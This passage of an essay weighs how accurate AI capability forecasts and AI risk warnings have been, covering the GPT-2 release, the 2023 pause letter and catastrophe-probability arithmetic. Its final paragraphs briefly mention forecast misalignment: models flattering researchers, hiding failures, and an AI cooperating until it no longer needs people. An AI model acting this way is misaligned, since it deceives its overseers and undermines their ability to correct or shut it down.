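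The errors run in both directions. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades five prominent predictions, four of which failed because they forecast too much too soon. One was Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Another came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals were still training radiologists in 2026. The Ledger collects what it calls the loudest predictions, so its failure rate shows little about forecasters in general. The State of AI Report is a fairer sample because it makes about ten predictions every year and grades them all the next. Of 69 so far, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. But these predictions don't include probabilities,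 so even this record can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do on tests with clear answers, and some have overestimated how quickly it would change work. Todd notes that most of them rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Some test forecasts were too high. The AI Futures Project mentions a survey in which people expected AI to reach 88% on the bug-fixing test by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. Company leaders slightly overestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd suggests that listeners should have taken their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months".

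### Which warnings were false alarms

In late 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem" among people who warn about AI, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". A warning is a false alarm only if it predicted some harm, its conditions were met, and the harm did not occur in the time given. Specific predictions of an AI catastrophe by a date now past are hard to find. Critics more often cite the pause letter and the warnings about GPT-2.

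OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Headlines called the model "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI had written that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" to withhold it and would discuss the matter again in six months. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

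After November anyone could use the full model, so the feared harm was possible, but no major abuse of GPT-2 came to light. The concern about GPT-2 was too high. Later models did write convincing spam, but they were far more capable, so they don't show that the worry about GPT-2 was justified. The delay could still have been reasonable. Suppose a delay costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if the danger is real. Waiting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. At 5%, a sensible company waits even though nothing would have happened 19 times out of 20, so a company that never had such a false alarm would be taking too much risk.

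The pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. It gave no date or probability for any disaster. Only its claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks can be checked against later events, and that claim has held up well.

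No laboratory paused, and companies have since trained many models stronger than GPT-4, so the letter's condition was met. Its defenders can still say that "can pose" is compatible with a small risk. Suppose one reader of the letter thought that the models of the next three years had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thought 0.1%. The absence of a catastrophe favours the second reader's estimate by a factor of only about 1.05. It counts heavily only against someone who thought disaster was likely just above GPT-4. The letter didn't claim that, but it also gave no reason for placing the line at GPT-4 rather than higher.

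A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that if people built "a superhumanly smart AI" under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone would die. This is a much stronger prediction, but its condition has not been met. Today's models outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they do not yet outperform the best experts across almost all tasks. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore little evidence against his warning. This defense holds only if "superhumanly smart" has a fixed meaning, because otherwise he could say of every new model that it wasn't smart enough. Lifland and colleagues define a suitable milestone, an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and each puts the chance of it arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

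Some of the loss of trust comes from safety limits that were too low. In 2023 the non-profit The Future Society proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, including withdrawing any that developers could not show to be trustworthy. Meta's Llama 2, which used about 8 × 10²³, was already freely available and caused no catastrophe. The proposal was not a prediction, so it cannot be scored as true or false, but people who see harmless models far beyond a proposed limit have reason to doubt whoever set it.

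### From capability to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two estimates:

chance of catastrophe = chance that AI reaches the dangerous ability × chance of catastrophe if it does

A good record on capability is evidence about the first estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the first estimate at 60% and the second at 50%, for a total of 30%, and a sceptic puts them at 10% and 2%, for a total of 0.2%. The forecaster then predicts a series of capabilities correctly, and the sceptic accepts the 60% figure. The sceptic's total rises sixfold, to 1.2%, but the forecaster's is still 25 times higher.

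The record could also bear on the second estimate if the successful predictions had come from a theory of how AI behaves, but most of them didn't. Nardo attributes them to trusting straight lines on a logarithmic chart, and extending such a line requires no view on whether AI will turn against people. Nardo also credits these forecasters with foreseeing misalignment by reasoning about concepts, but AI 2027's predictions about misalignment, such as models that flatter researchers or hide their failures, described behaviour already familiar in 2025. The second estimate also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond to danger, which the same forecasters have predicted worst.

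The effect on sceptics' views depends on why they thought the risk was low. Those who were calm because they thought AI would need decades to do original mathematics have lost that reason, but those who expected capable AI soon and thought developers would keep it under control have lost much less. For both groups, good forecasts of capability are a reason to prepare earlier, because a safeguard that takes two years to build has to be started at least two years before the ability arrives.

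The forecasts for 2027 may provide the first direct evidence on the second estimate. If an AI that can replace human researchers arrives and its developers can still correct it and shut it down, that would count against the ending of AI 2027 in which everyone dies, though only a little at first, because in that ending the AI cooperates until it no longer needs people.
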